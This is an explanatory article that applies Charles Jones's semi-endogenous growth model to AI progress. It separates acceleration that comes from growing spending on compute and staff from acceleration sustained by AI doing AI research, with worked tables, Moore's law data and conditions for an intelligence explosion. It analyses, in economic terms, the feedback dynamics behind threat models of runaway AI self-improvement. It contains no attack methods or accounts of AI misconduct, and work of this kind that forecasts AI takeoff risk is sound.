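# Input-driven and returns-driven acceleration in AI progress

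## Two ways AI progress can speed up

By several measures, artificial intelligence (AI) has improved faster since 2024 than it did before. Whether it will keep speeding up depends on why it sped up. One cause is that AI companies have spent more money, bought more chips and hired more researchers. This kind of speed-up tends to fade once spending stops growing fast. The other cause is that AI systems have begun to do part of the research that improves AI. If they do it well enough, each advance brings the next one sooner, and progress could keep accelerating without more chips or staff. Economists and AI researchers separate the two causes using a small growth model that the economist Charles Jones developed to explain the growth of whole economies.

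### Compute, software and research

AI developers can improve their systems by using more compute, the computing power of the chips that train and run them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet GPT-3 could hold a conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. Developers can also improve the software, which includes the model's design, the training method, the data, and the tools built around the finished system. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly a software improvement on GPT-3.5, with about the same performance at higher speed and lower cost.

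Software efficiency, written A, is how much AI capability or work a fixed amount of compute yields, given current algorithms and data. If A doubles, a developer can train an equally able model with half the compute, or run twice as many copies of an equally able model on the same chips. Developers often use the saved compute for a more capable model instead. A single A is a simplification, because training and running efficiency can improve at different rates.

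Research input, written R, is the effort that produces gains in A. It includes human researchers, AI systems that do research, and the compute that both use for experiments. Software gains feed back into research much faster than hardware gains. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, while factories and construction usually delay better chips by years.

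The growth rate of A, written g, is its proportional growth per year. The unit here is the log point, the natural logarithm of the year's growth factor, so a doubling each year is 0.69 and a quadrupling is 1.39. Acceleration means a rise in g. Growth can be very fast without any acceleration, as these invented numbers show:

| Year | A, steady growth | g in the past year | A, accelerating growth | g in the past year |
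|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 1.39 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.39 | 6 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 64 | 1.39 | 24 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 256 | 1.39 | 120 | 1.61 |

On the steady path, A quadruples every year. The yearly gains grow (3, 12, 48, 192), so the line looks explosive on an ordinary chart, but the growth rate stays constant. On the accelerating path, A doubles in the first year, triples in the second, quadruples in the third, and grows fivefold in the fourth. After four years, A is still less than half its level on the steady path. If both patterns continue, the accelerating path overtakes the steady one in year six, at 5,040 against 4,096.

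A growth rate can also rise once and then stay constant, which is hard to distinguish from a continuing rise in real data. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, fitted several curves to four records of what AI models can do and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the four records showed strong evidence of a speed-up. Across those three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with a steeper line for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That pattern means progress moved once to a faster but steady pace. On any single record, though, some curves that keep bending upward also did well. Because compute and software both contribute to what models can do, these records cannot show on their own which of the two sped up.

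### Good's argument and its missing step

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the best-known argument for lasting acceleration in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual activities could design even better machines. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

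Good's conclusion also assumes that the difficulty of finding improvements does not rise faster than the machines' ability to find them. If it does, progress slows down, even if each machine is a better designer than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

A toy model from Forethought shows how progress can slow even while the number of AI researchers keeps doubling. Suppose a fixed stock of chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the AI's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Now suppose that each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before. The two researchers take three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers then take four and a half months to write the eighteen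 needed for the third doubling.

If each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, progress speeds up instead of slowing down. Two researchers write the next three papers in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes even less time. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but Good's conclusion holds only if the difficulty grows more slowly than the number of researchers.

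In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) named the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement comes from using better thinking to improve thinking. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had stated the premise as a "proportionality thesis" that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Good's argument needs a quantitative premise of this kind, which could turn out to be false.

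Feedback loops are common. As Chan and colleagues note, better computer chips run better chip-design software, which helps design better chips, and nobody expects an explosion from that loop alone. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" causes much of the confusion. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others for AI that improves itself with full autonomy. METR's researchers stopped using the phrase as a technical term and instead ask how strong the feedback is.

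### The Jones law of motion

Jones introduced his model in 1995. Economists call it semi-endogenous: growth comes from research inside the model, but because ideas get harder to find, lasting growth needs ever more research input. Its central equation is a law of motion, meaning a rule that gives the speed of change at each moment from the state of things at that moment. For AI software it reads:

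dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the amount by which software efficiency rises per unit of time. On the right, δ (delta) is a constant for the general productivity of research. A higher δ makes progress faster at any given R and A. The other two terms are easier to read after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into the growth rate:

g = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) writes the law in this second form, without the constant. More research input raises the growth rate, and past progress lowers it.

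**Lambda (λ)** measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to more research input at a given time. If λ is 1, doubling the input doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the input raises the pace by only about 41 percent. Values below 1 reflect duplicated effort, time lost to coordination, and work that has to wait for earlier results however many people are free to do it.

**Beta (β)** measures how quickly further progress gets harder as software efficiency (A) rises, much as a new runner may cut a tenth from her five-kilometre time within weeks but need years to cut the next tenth. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same research input produces. If β is 0.5, each doubling cuts that rate by about 29 percent, and if β is zero, progress never gets harder.

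Jones's example from industry is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The pace held steady for decades, but by the end of the period each doubling took 18 times the research effort it had in the early 1970s. Jones argues that if ideas had stayed as easy to find, the growth rate would have risen 18-fold along with the effort instead of staying constant.

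The exponent 1−β in the original equation combines two effects of past discoveries, which give researchers better methods to build on but also use up the easy ideas. When β is between 0 and 1, the better methods have the larger effect on absolute gains, so a given research effort adds more to A as A rises, though proportionally less. When β is above 1, the absolute gains shrink too. R includes the research that AI systems do, so β excludes it.

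Dividing lambda by beta gives the returns to research:

r = λ / β

r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, the total of all research done so far. When λ is below 1, this assumes that research input has grown at a steady rate. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research input doubles software efficiency twice, a fourfold gain. If r is 0.5, it produces half a doubling, a gain of about 41 percent. Less duplication raises r, and a faster rise in difficulty lowers it.

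Two fields can share the same r and still react differently to a sudden change. For example, λ and β might both be 1 in one field and 0.5 in another, so r is 1 in both. If research input doubles overnight, the pace of progress doubles in the first field and rises by 41 percent in the second, but rising difficulty then erodes the gain faster in the first. So r describes the long-run effect of research effort, while the size and length of a burst depend on λ and β separately.

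*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) instead uses r for the whole exponent on A once AI does all the research, which is 1 + λ − β. Ord's r and the ratio λ / β both cross 1 where λ equals β, but elsewhere they usually differ. For example, when λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 2 and Ord's r is 1.5.

### The frozen-inputs test

A thought experiment separates the two ways AI progress can speed up. Suppose the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stopped growing today, and the company kept dividing its chips between research and customers as before. Would the growth rate of software efficiency keep rising?

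Acceleration is **input-driven** if it comes from faster growth in money, compute or staff supplied from outside the feedback loop. It is **returns-driven** if better AI adds enough research input to outweigh the rising difficulty of further progress. Cunningham and colleagues call it "self-sustaining acceleration" when AI can accelerate its own progress without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs.

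Under the Jones law, when humans do all the research, holding staff and chips fixed also holds R fixed. A keeps rising, so A^(−β) keeps shrinking and the growth rate of A falls.

When AI systems do some of the research, R can rise even after the freeze. Each gain in A lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, so R^λ rises while A^(−β) falls. The growth rate rises only if the added research outweighs the added difficulty. Whether it does depends on r and on how much of the research AI does.

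Yudkowsky describes a physical system that crossed a similar threshold, though he warns that the example proves nothing about AI. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. With each pull, the neutron level rose and then settled at a new plateau. After the last pull, it kept rising, doubling every two minutes while the rod stayed in place, until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. If the growth rate of AI software is compared to the neutron level, input-driven acceleration resembles the early pulls, when each further rise required another pull.

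The result of the test can change over time. Returns-driven acceleration can end when a part of the work that AI cannot speed up begins to hold back the rest. Progress can still be fast when the result is negative, because a high growth rate can fall for some time and still be high.

Real progress can mix the two kinds of acceleration, and no company will freeze its hiring and chip purchases to separate them. METR examined one case from the inside in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes most of the current acceleration at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to help from AI, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

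Even an acceleration that comes mostly from AI's help could fail the test. A new AI tool may give researchers a single boost that wears off as ideas get harder to find. The help may also depend on a growing supply of chips to run the AI, in which case a freeze would end the acceleration. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also raises the possibility that handing more research to AI is just the next step needed to maintain the current pace. The Jones law allows for this, since R must rise as A rises just to keep g constant.

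Revenue from AI makes some accelerations harder to classify. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more compute. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* likens this loop to a flywheel. An acceleration that runs through it is not returns-driven, because it would stop if the stock of chips stopped growing. But the money comes from AI's own success, so the spending on compute is part of the feedback loop.

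## What happens after a surge in research inputs

Suppose an AI company rapidly hires researchers and buys chips for five years, then slows down. Software progress accelerates during the boom. We can also use the Jones law to calculate the path of the growth rate after spending levels off, and so how much of the boom's faster progress lasts. In this first case, people and purchased chips supply all the research input, and AI systems do none of the research.

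### How the growth rate adjusts

In its growth-rate form the law is g = δ · R^λ · A^(−β). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln g = ln δ + λ · ln R − β · ln A

Let n be the growth rate of research input, in log points per year like g. At any moment ln R is rising at rate n and ln A at rate g, while δ stays constant. So the growth rate itself changes at the proportional rate

(dg/dt) / g = λn − βg

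Growth in research input pushes the growth rate up by λn, and rising difficulty pulls it down by βg. The pull gets stronger as progress gets faster, because fast progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The growth rate therefore moves towards the point where the two forces cancel, λn = βg, which gives

g = (λ/β) · n = r · n

In the long run, the growth rate of software efficiency depends on how fast research input grows, not on how large it is. A laboratory with 10,000 researchers will have better software than one with 100, but if both grow their staff at the same rate, their software will eventually improve at the same rate.

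Economists call the path from one long-run rate to another transitional dynamics. The easiest way to find it is to work with u = 1/g, the number of years it takes, at the current pace, to gain one log point (a 2.7-fold improvement). The proportional change in u is the proportional change in g with its sign reversed, so (du/dt)/u = βg − λn. Multiply both sides by u, remember that g times u is 1, and the result is

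du/dt = β − λn · u

This equation is linear, and from any starting value u₀ its solution is

u(t) = β/(λn) + [u₀ − β/(λn)] · e^(−λnt)

If research input stops growing altogether, n is zero and u simply rises by β every year:

u(t) = u₀ + βt

In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Jones (2002) used the same solution to ask what would happen to American productivity if the share of people doing research stopped rising.

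### A boom and its aftermath

This example uses illustrative values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so r is 1.2. Before the boom, research input grows at 0.20 (about 22 percent a year), and the growth rate of software efficiency has settled at 1.2 × 0.20 = 0.24. At that pace A doubles in just under three years.

Then research input grows at 0.86 for five years, which multiplies it by 2.4 each year and by 74 over the whole boom. The growth rate of A climbs to about 0.83, a doubling every ten months. It would have approached 1.03 if the boom had gone on indefinitely. Instead the boom ends, and research input either grows slowly, at 0.10, or stops growing:

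| Years after the boom | g if n falls to 0.10 | g if n falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Long run | 0.12 | 0 |

The last column can be checked by hand. At the end of the boom, u is 1.21. Five years of rising difficulty add 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, which raises u to 3.71, and 1/3.71 is about 0.27.

In the middle column, the company increases its research input by about 10 percent a year, but the growth rate still falls by a quarter in the first year. To hold the growth rate at 0.83, the company would have to increase research input at a rate of 0.83/1.2, or 0.69, which means doubling it every year. An input-driven acceleration can therefore reverse while spending is still rising, once input growth falls below g/r.

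Software efficiency keeps rising after the boom. It rises about 15-fold during the boom, then another 12-fold over the next five years if research input grows slowly, or 9-fold if it does not grow at all. Proportional progress in those five years nearly matches that of the boom because the company still has 74 times the research effort it started with. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives a general solution in which A^β rises over any period in proportion to the sum of R^λ over that period, whatever path R takes. A therefore rises as long as anybody does research. With β at 0.5 and research input constant, the square root of A rises linearly, so the yearly gains in A keep getting larger even as its growth rate falls.

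The growth rate drops quickly at first and then more and more slowly. If research input is held constant, the growth rate g halves after 1/(βg) years, about 2.4 in this example. By then g is half as large, so the next halving takes twice as long.

A larger β shortens these times, even if r stays at 1.2. If λ is 1 and β is 0.83, the same boom lifts the growth rate to 0.99, and five years of frozen inputs bring it down to 0.19. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, the boom lifts it only to 0.54, but it is still 0.32 after the same five years.

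The growth rate fades in all of these examples, even though r is above 1 in each. When research input comes from outside, the long-run growth rate of A is r times that of R, so it is zero if R stops growing. A higher r slows the fade if it comes from a lower β. With β at 0.2 and λ still at 0.6, r is 3, and a field whose growth rate starts at 0.83 still grows at 0.45 after five years without any growth in inputs. The value r = 1 becomes a threshold only when gains in A add to R.

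The smooth fade depends partly on the assumption that knowledge never becomes obsolete. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) study a related model in which part of the stock of knowledge becomes obsolete each period. As in Jones's model, a higher research share raises the level of knowledge and shapes the transition but does not change long-run growth. If existing knowledge helps new discoveries on balance, and returns diminish strongly enough, the economy settles down from any starting point. If existing knowledge hinders new discoveries strongly enough, growth can oscillate. After a burst of discovery, new ideas become so hard to find that they no longer replace the obsolete ones. The stock then shrinks, discovery gets easier, and the cycle repeats. The economists present these cyclical cases as a stress test of the theory and do not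 claim that real economies have such parameters.

### Moore's law

Computer chips are the best-documented case of research effort rising as progress gets harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treated a technology's growth rate as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces. They tracked both factors across a range of industries, products and firms, dividing research spending by researchers' wages to count researchers consistently over time. For chips, they found that the research effort behind each doubling of density had risen 18-fold since the early 1970s. They found rising effort and falling output per researcher everywhere they looked.

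These numbers also give a rough value of r. Density doubled about every two years, or around 20 times in four decades, while research effort rose 18-fold, a little over four doublings. If both grew at roughly steady rates, r for Moore's law is close to 5. That is far above 1, yet the industry had to keep adding researchers to maintain the two-year doubling time. If the number of researchers had stayed at its early-1970s level, then after forty years a doubling of density would have taken seven and a half years if λ is 1 (which makes β 0.2), or nearly five years if λ is 0.5 (which makes β 0.1).

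The estimate of r depends heavily on which researchers are counted. Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow count, such as the people working on the leading projects in a young field, grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from so few, and therefore yields a lower r. Bloom and colleagues chose their cases mainly by whether they could match a research series to an output series. They wanted to include the falling price of light but gave up because the relevant research ranged from electric generators to LEDs. Their cases are therefore not a random sample of technologies, though it would be a strange coincidence if only the measurable ones had falling research productivity.

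### Half a century of rising inputs in the United States

Jones (2002) argues that American growth since 1950 has been steady because schooling and research effort rose, not because the economy had settled into its long-run state. Income per person grew at about 1.8 percent a year for 125 years, with little trend in the growth rate, but both inputs rose strongly over at least the last 50 of those years. Between 1950 and 1993, the average schooling of American adults rose from about 8.5 years to 12.5. Across the G-5 economies (the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain), the share of workers doing research more than quadrupled.

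Each increase in schooling or in the research share raises growth temporarily. A long series of such increases can hold growth at a constant rate above what the economy could sustain without them. Jones calls this a constant growth path, and keeps the usual term "balanced growth path" for steady growth that could last forever.

To measure the lift, he broke down the growth of output per hour from 1950 to 1993. For schooling, he used the standard estimate from wage studies that an extra year makes a worker about 7 percent more productive. For research, he used the Jones law with r set at 0.27, the value that makes the parts add up to total growth. This agreed fairly well with his direct statistical estimates, which ranged from about 0.05 to 0.33.

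| Source of growth in US output per hour, 1950–1993 | Percentage points a year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Rising share of workers in research (G-5) | 0.97 | 49% |
| Rising schooling | 0.63 | 32% |
| Growth of the G-5 workforce | 0.32 | 16% |
| More capital relative to output | 0.09 | 4% |
| Workers moving from production to research | −0.01 | −1% |
| Total | 2.00 | 100% |

About 80 percent of the growth came from increases in schooling and in the share of workers doing research. Neither can rise forever, because lifespan limits years of schooling and the share of workers in research cannot exceed 100 percent. Once both level off, the model's long-run growth rate is only about 0.3 percent a year.

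Productivity growth would fall slowly once the research share stopped rising. Jones started from the period's average growth of 1.46 percent a year and found that, with mid-range parameter values, growth falls halfway to its long-run rate in about 26 years. Across the combinations he tried, this takes from 3 to 82 years. A common linear approximation near the long-run rate gives 139 years for the mid-range case, because it misses the steep early decline, when growth is still far above that rate. Even so, the effect on living standards builds slowly. Fifty years after the research share stops rising, productivity is still rising but is 17 to 32 percent below its old trend, depending on λ.

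This is weaker evidence than the Moore's law figures. Jones observed the rise in inputs directly, but they had not levelled off, so he could not observe whether a slowdown followed. The 80 percent figure is derived from the Jones law, which is assumed to hold. It holds up fairly well when other assumptions change. If a quarter of all growth came from things outside the model, schooling and research would still account for at least 60 percent.

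Jones was also cautious about when any slowdown would come. Fewer than one worker in a hundred did research by the official definition, so that share could still rise a great deal. And American growth had continued after an earlier temporary boost ended. In the nineteenth century, much of the growth came from a rising rate of investment in machines and buildings, and when that rate stopped rising, schooling and research took its place.

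In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023), Jones updates the accounting and again describes these sources of growth as "inherently temporary". Fernald and Jones, in *The Future of US Economic Growth*, attribute more than three quarters of growth since 1950 to rising schooling and research intensity. They expect growth to slow at some point, though researchers in China, India and other emerging economies could delay this for a few decades. They also say that AI might replace workers to some extent and lead to higher growth, which the accounting cannot rule out.

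### The theory without a fade

Other growth economists think that a permanent rise in research effort can raise growth permanently. They call their theory fully endogenous, or Schumpeterian after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. In their account, a growing economy needs more researchers because it has more products. As the population grows, firms bring out more kinds of goods, and each improvement in quality then reaches a smaller part of the economy. What matters is research effort per product line. If Q stands for the number of product lines, a simple version in the notation used so far is

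g = δ · (R/Q)^λ

Beta no longer appears. In the theory, technology becomes more complex, but better equipment and more productive researchers are assumed to make up for it. Because Q grows along with the economy, R/Q behaves much like the share of the economy's resources that goes to research.

A surge in research inputs raises the growth rate at first under both theories, but the increase lasts only under the Schumpeterian theory. If the research share doubles and stays there, with λ at 0.6, the growth rate jumps by 52 percent in both cases. Under the Jones law, with β at 0.5, it then gradually returns to its original level, and A ends up about 2.3 times as high as it would otherwise have been. Under the Schumpeterian theory, the growth rate stays 52 percent higher for as long as the share stays doubled. That higher rate is steady, so a one-time rise in research effort does not produce continuing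 acceleration under either theory.

Both theories replaced an older one, in which growth rose with the total number of researchers and nothing offset this effect. Jones refuted it in 1995 by pointing out that the number of scientists and engineers in US research had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, while productivity growth had not risen. Both newer theories can explain this record, one because ideas get harder to find and the other because the number of products grows.

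Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, tested the two explanations on American data from 1950 to 2000. If ideas get harder to find, steady productivity growth needs steady growth in the number of researchers. But the growth rate of the research workforce fell by more than two-thirds after 1953, both in the United States and in the G-5 as a whole. Productivity growth averaged 1.4 percent a year and showed no significant trend. It dipped before 1975 and recovered afterwards, whereas the Jones law predicts that it would either decline throughout or rise and then fall. Research spending stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent of American GDP from 1957 to 2000. The Schumpeterian theory predicts this combination of a roughly constant share and roughly constant growth.

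Ha and Howitt supported this with two statistical tests. In the first, they did not find the stable long-run relationship between the level of productivity and the amount of research that the Jones law requires. The ratio of research to the size of the economy did pass the matching test for the Schumpeterian theory. In the second, they fitted the semi-endogenous and Schumpeterian theories to the data up to 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995 and predicted productivity in the remaining years. Across twelve forecasts, the average error was 8.51 for the semi-endogenous theory and 4.35 for the Schumpeterian theory. The semi-endogenous forecasts repeatedly predicted a slowdown that had not occurred by 2000.

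The forecasting result is the most striking of these, but it depends largely on one episode, the recovery of productivity growth in the last quarter of the century. When Ha and Howitt fitted the theories to the whole period instead of forecasting, neither fit the data much better than a straight line.

The results also depend on whether military research is counted. Space and defence made up more than half of American research spending in some years and grew very fast in the 1950s and early 1960s. When Ha and Howitt excluded them, the growth rate of the research workforce no longer had a significant downward trend, and the research share of GDP rose steadily. They acknowledge that these trends fit the Jones law better, although the forecasts and the tests for long-run relationships still favoured Schumpeterian theory. They prefer to count all research, arguing that much of the modern computer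 and aircraft industries grew out of defence projects. They do not call any of their tests decisive.

A defender of the Jones law can also argue that if the fade takes decades, fifty years of data may be too short to show it. Ha and Howitt grant the possibility, but reply that the theory's long-run predictions would then have little use for policy and be untestable with the available data. The two camps also differ on what makes a theory plausible. Jones objects that the Schumpeterian result needs two separate quantities to take exactly the right values: past progress must have no net effect on growth, and the number of products must keep exact pace with the population. Ha and Howitt count this as a strength, because a theory with fewer free parameters is easier to refute.

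Estimates of the returns to existing knowledge do not settle which of the two theories is right. Ha and Howitt cite an analysis of 41 countries in which those returns were almost exactly constant, as their theory requires. Erdil and colleagues cite a survey of many such estimates that found weakly diminishing returns, which implies a small but positive beta. They also report that including measured research input often does not significantly improve the model's fit to the data. These data may be too noisy to distinguish between the two theories.

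For a single technology, the evidence leans towards Jones. A growing variety of goods can hide the effect of research on a whole economy, but it does not easily explain why doubling the density of a chip came to require 18 times as many researchers. AI software is more like chips than like the American economy.

Software also improves much faster than American productivity, so it should take less time to tell which theory is right. With frozen inputs, the growth rate halves after 1/(βg) years. For American productivity, growing at 1.46 percent a year with Jones's middling parameters (β = 2.5), that is 27 years. For software that improves at 0.83 a year with β = 0.5, it is less than two and a half years. The halving would take some 24 years only if β were very small, around 0.05, and the two theories would then give nearly the same forecast over any period that matters for planning.

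## What changes when AI does the research

Once AI systems do all the research, the Jones law gives an exact condition for progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

### The Jones law with AI researchers

Let C be the compute that a company uses to run AI researchers. If A doubles, the same compute runs twice as many of them, so research input is

R = A · C

Putting this into the Jones law, g = δ · R^λ · A^(−β), gives

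g = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

The exponent on A is now λ − β, because a gain in A adds researchers as well as difficulty. If c is the growth rate of compute, the growth rate of A changes at the proportional rate

(dg/dt) / g = (λ − β)g + λc

This is the earlier equation, λn − βg, with n replaced by g + c, because research input now grows at the sum of the growth rates of software and compute.

With compute fixed, c is zero and only the first term remains. Growth then accelerates if r (λ/β) is above 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and slows down if r is below 1. When r is above 1, a doubling of cumulative research more than doubles software efficiency. This more than doubles the research force, which is more than the next doubling of cumulative research requires.

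In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, efficiency gains even at today's pace would multiply the AI research force 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

### Can more copies replace better researchers?

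The equation R = A · C assumes that research input rises in proportion to software efficiency. This assumption is easiest to defend if A measures the efficiency of running AI systems. Halving the compute each AI researcher needs doubles the number a company can run, and each of them is as good as before.

A company may instead use efficiency gains in training to build a more capable system, which gives it better researchers but not more of them. Chan and colleagues get the same equation in this case by assuming that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers. They call that assumption potentially questionable.

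In a more general version, R is proportional to A^φ · C, where φ (phi) is the number of times research input doubles when A doubles once. The condition for acceleration then becomes φ · r > 1, so r must exceed 2 if φ is 0.5, but only 0.67 if φ is 1.5.

Tadepalli objects to treating the number and quality of researchers as interchangeable at all. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

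The objection can also support acceleration. If many mediocre researchers cannot replace one brilliant one, extra copies are worth less than the equation implies, but better systems are worth more. Chan and colleagues give the second point as a reason r could understate the feedback. Ord calls the model in which A is efficiency a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He thinks it gives something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on raising intelligence whenever that was more productive.

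The equation also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which could hold back even a very large AI workforce.

### Whether growth accelerates, and how fast

The returns to research settle whether growth accelerates on fixed compute, but not how fast. The speed depends on the difference λ − β. As before, let u be 1/g. With fixed compute, u changes in a straight line:

u(t) = u₀ − (λ − β)t

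Take the company from the earlier example at the end of its boom, with λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and a growth rate of 0.83. Suppose that AI systems replace all its researchers on that day and at first supply exactly the same research input. The company then freezes its compute. The table compares this with the earlier case, in which people did the research and the company froze its staff and chips:

| Years after the freeze | g with human researchers | g with AI researchers |
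|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.10 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 1.64 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 3.2 |

With AI researchers, u falls by 0.1 a year instead of rising by 0.5 a year as it does with human researchers. It starts at 1.21, so it reaches zero after about 12 years. At that point, which mathematicians call a singularity, g and A are both infinite.

The acceleration starts slowly. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by only about 7 percent, because 2^0.1 is 1.07. The growth rate takes six years to double, and by then A has risen about a thousandfold. Most of the acceleration comes in the last few years before the singularity.

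Other values of λ and β with the same r of 1.2 give very different dates. The singularity is about 7 years away if λ is 1 and β is 0.83, and about 24 years away if λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25. A field can also have a much higher r without accelerating faster. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, r is 2, but λ − β is still 0.1, so the path is the same as in the table.

Chan and colleagues work through a faster case, with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, values taken from estimates for three fields of AI research. These give an r of about 1.39 and a λ − β of 0.39, so each doubling of A takes about 76 percent as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the growth rate rises tenfold in about 17 months.

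That speed depends on a λ above 1, which most versions of the Jones law rule out because parallel efforts overlap. If λ is 0.6 and β is low enough to keep r at 1.39, the same tenfold rise takes about three years.

Singularities in such models are not forecasts. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, and thinks the curve could fit for a while and then stop fitting. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. They also point out that economists have tested these models on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates discussed here.

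The singularity also depends on treating improvement as continuous, but in practice AI researchers need time to develop and train each new system. Ord proves that if this time cannot shrink towards zero, no singularity can occur, however much each system improves on the last, though the growth rate can still keep rising. A model's singularity date is therefore best read as a rough estimate of when the acceleration would become extreme or the model would break down.

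### Amplification below the threshold

When r is below 1, the feedback loop cannot sustain acceleration on its own, but it can greatly increase the effect of growing compute. Suppose λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, so r is 0.8, and compute grows at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year (about 65 percent annually).

If the AI researchers never improved, research input would grow only as fast as compute, and software efficiency would settle at a growth rate of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If they do improve, that 0.4 adds to the growth of research input and produces another 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 of software growth. The 0.32 in turn produces 0.256, and so on, for a total growth rate of 2.0.

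The same answer comes from setting the change in g to zero:

g = λc / (β − λ) = r · c / (1 − r)

The loop multiplies long-run growth by 1/(1 − r), which here is 5. The multiplier would be 2 at r = 0.5 and 10 at r = 0.9. At r = 1, any growth in compute makes software growth accelerate without end instead of settling at a steady rate.

The growth rate takes a long time to climb from 0.4 to 2.0. The table shows the climb after AI takes over the research, and what happens if compute stops growing in year 10:

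| Years after AI takes over | g if compute keeps growing | g if compute freezes in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 15 | 1.67 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 1.86 | 0.56 |
| 30 | 1.98 | 0.36 |

In the first ten years, AI does all the research and compute grows at a constant pace, while the growth rate more than triples. When compute stops growing in year 10, the growth rate starts to fall at once. This shows that the acceleration had not become self-sustaining, though an observer might reasonably have concluded that it had.

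After a freeze, growth halves in five years with or without the loop. It falls from its long-run rate of 2.0 to 1.0 with the loop, and from 0.4 to 0.2 without it. Growth with the loop remains five times as fast, so strong feedback can make a surge in compute far more productive without being a substitute for it.

These examples leave out the sudden jump in research input that could come when AI takes over research from people. Forethought treats this jump separately from whether progress keeps accelerating afterwards. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI takes about as much compute to run as today's systems.

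When r is below 1, acceleration can't last on fixed compute, but even a much smaller jump in research input can produce several years of very fast progress. Suppose research input rises tenfold overnight and compute then stays fixed, with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.5. The growth rate jumps from 0.4 to 1.0, then falls to 0.67 over the next five years. Software efficiency rises about 59-fold in those years, compared with 6-fold without the jump.

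### When people still do part of the research

AI companies have not automated all their research, so a more realistic equation includes human effort. Let L be that effort, and combine it with AI effort as follows:

R = (A · C)^a · L^(1−a)

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas mix, in which the exponent *a* is the automated share. A 1 percent rise in AI effort increases research input by *a* percent, and a 1 percent rise in human effort increases it by (1 − *a*) percent. This form assumes that AI effort can always make up for scarce human effort, which may be too optimistic.

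A gain in A now passes only partly into research input. With staff and compute fixed, the growth rate changes at the proportional rate

(dg/dt) / g = (aλ − β)g

Growth accelerates only if aλ exceeds β, that is, if a · r > 1. The automated share, a, must therefore exceed 0.83 if r is 1.2, but only 0.5 if r is 2. If r is 1 or less, even full automation is not enough.

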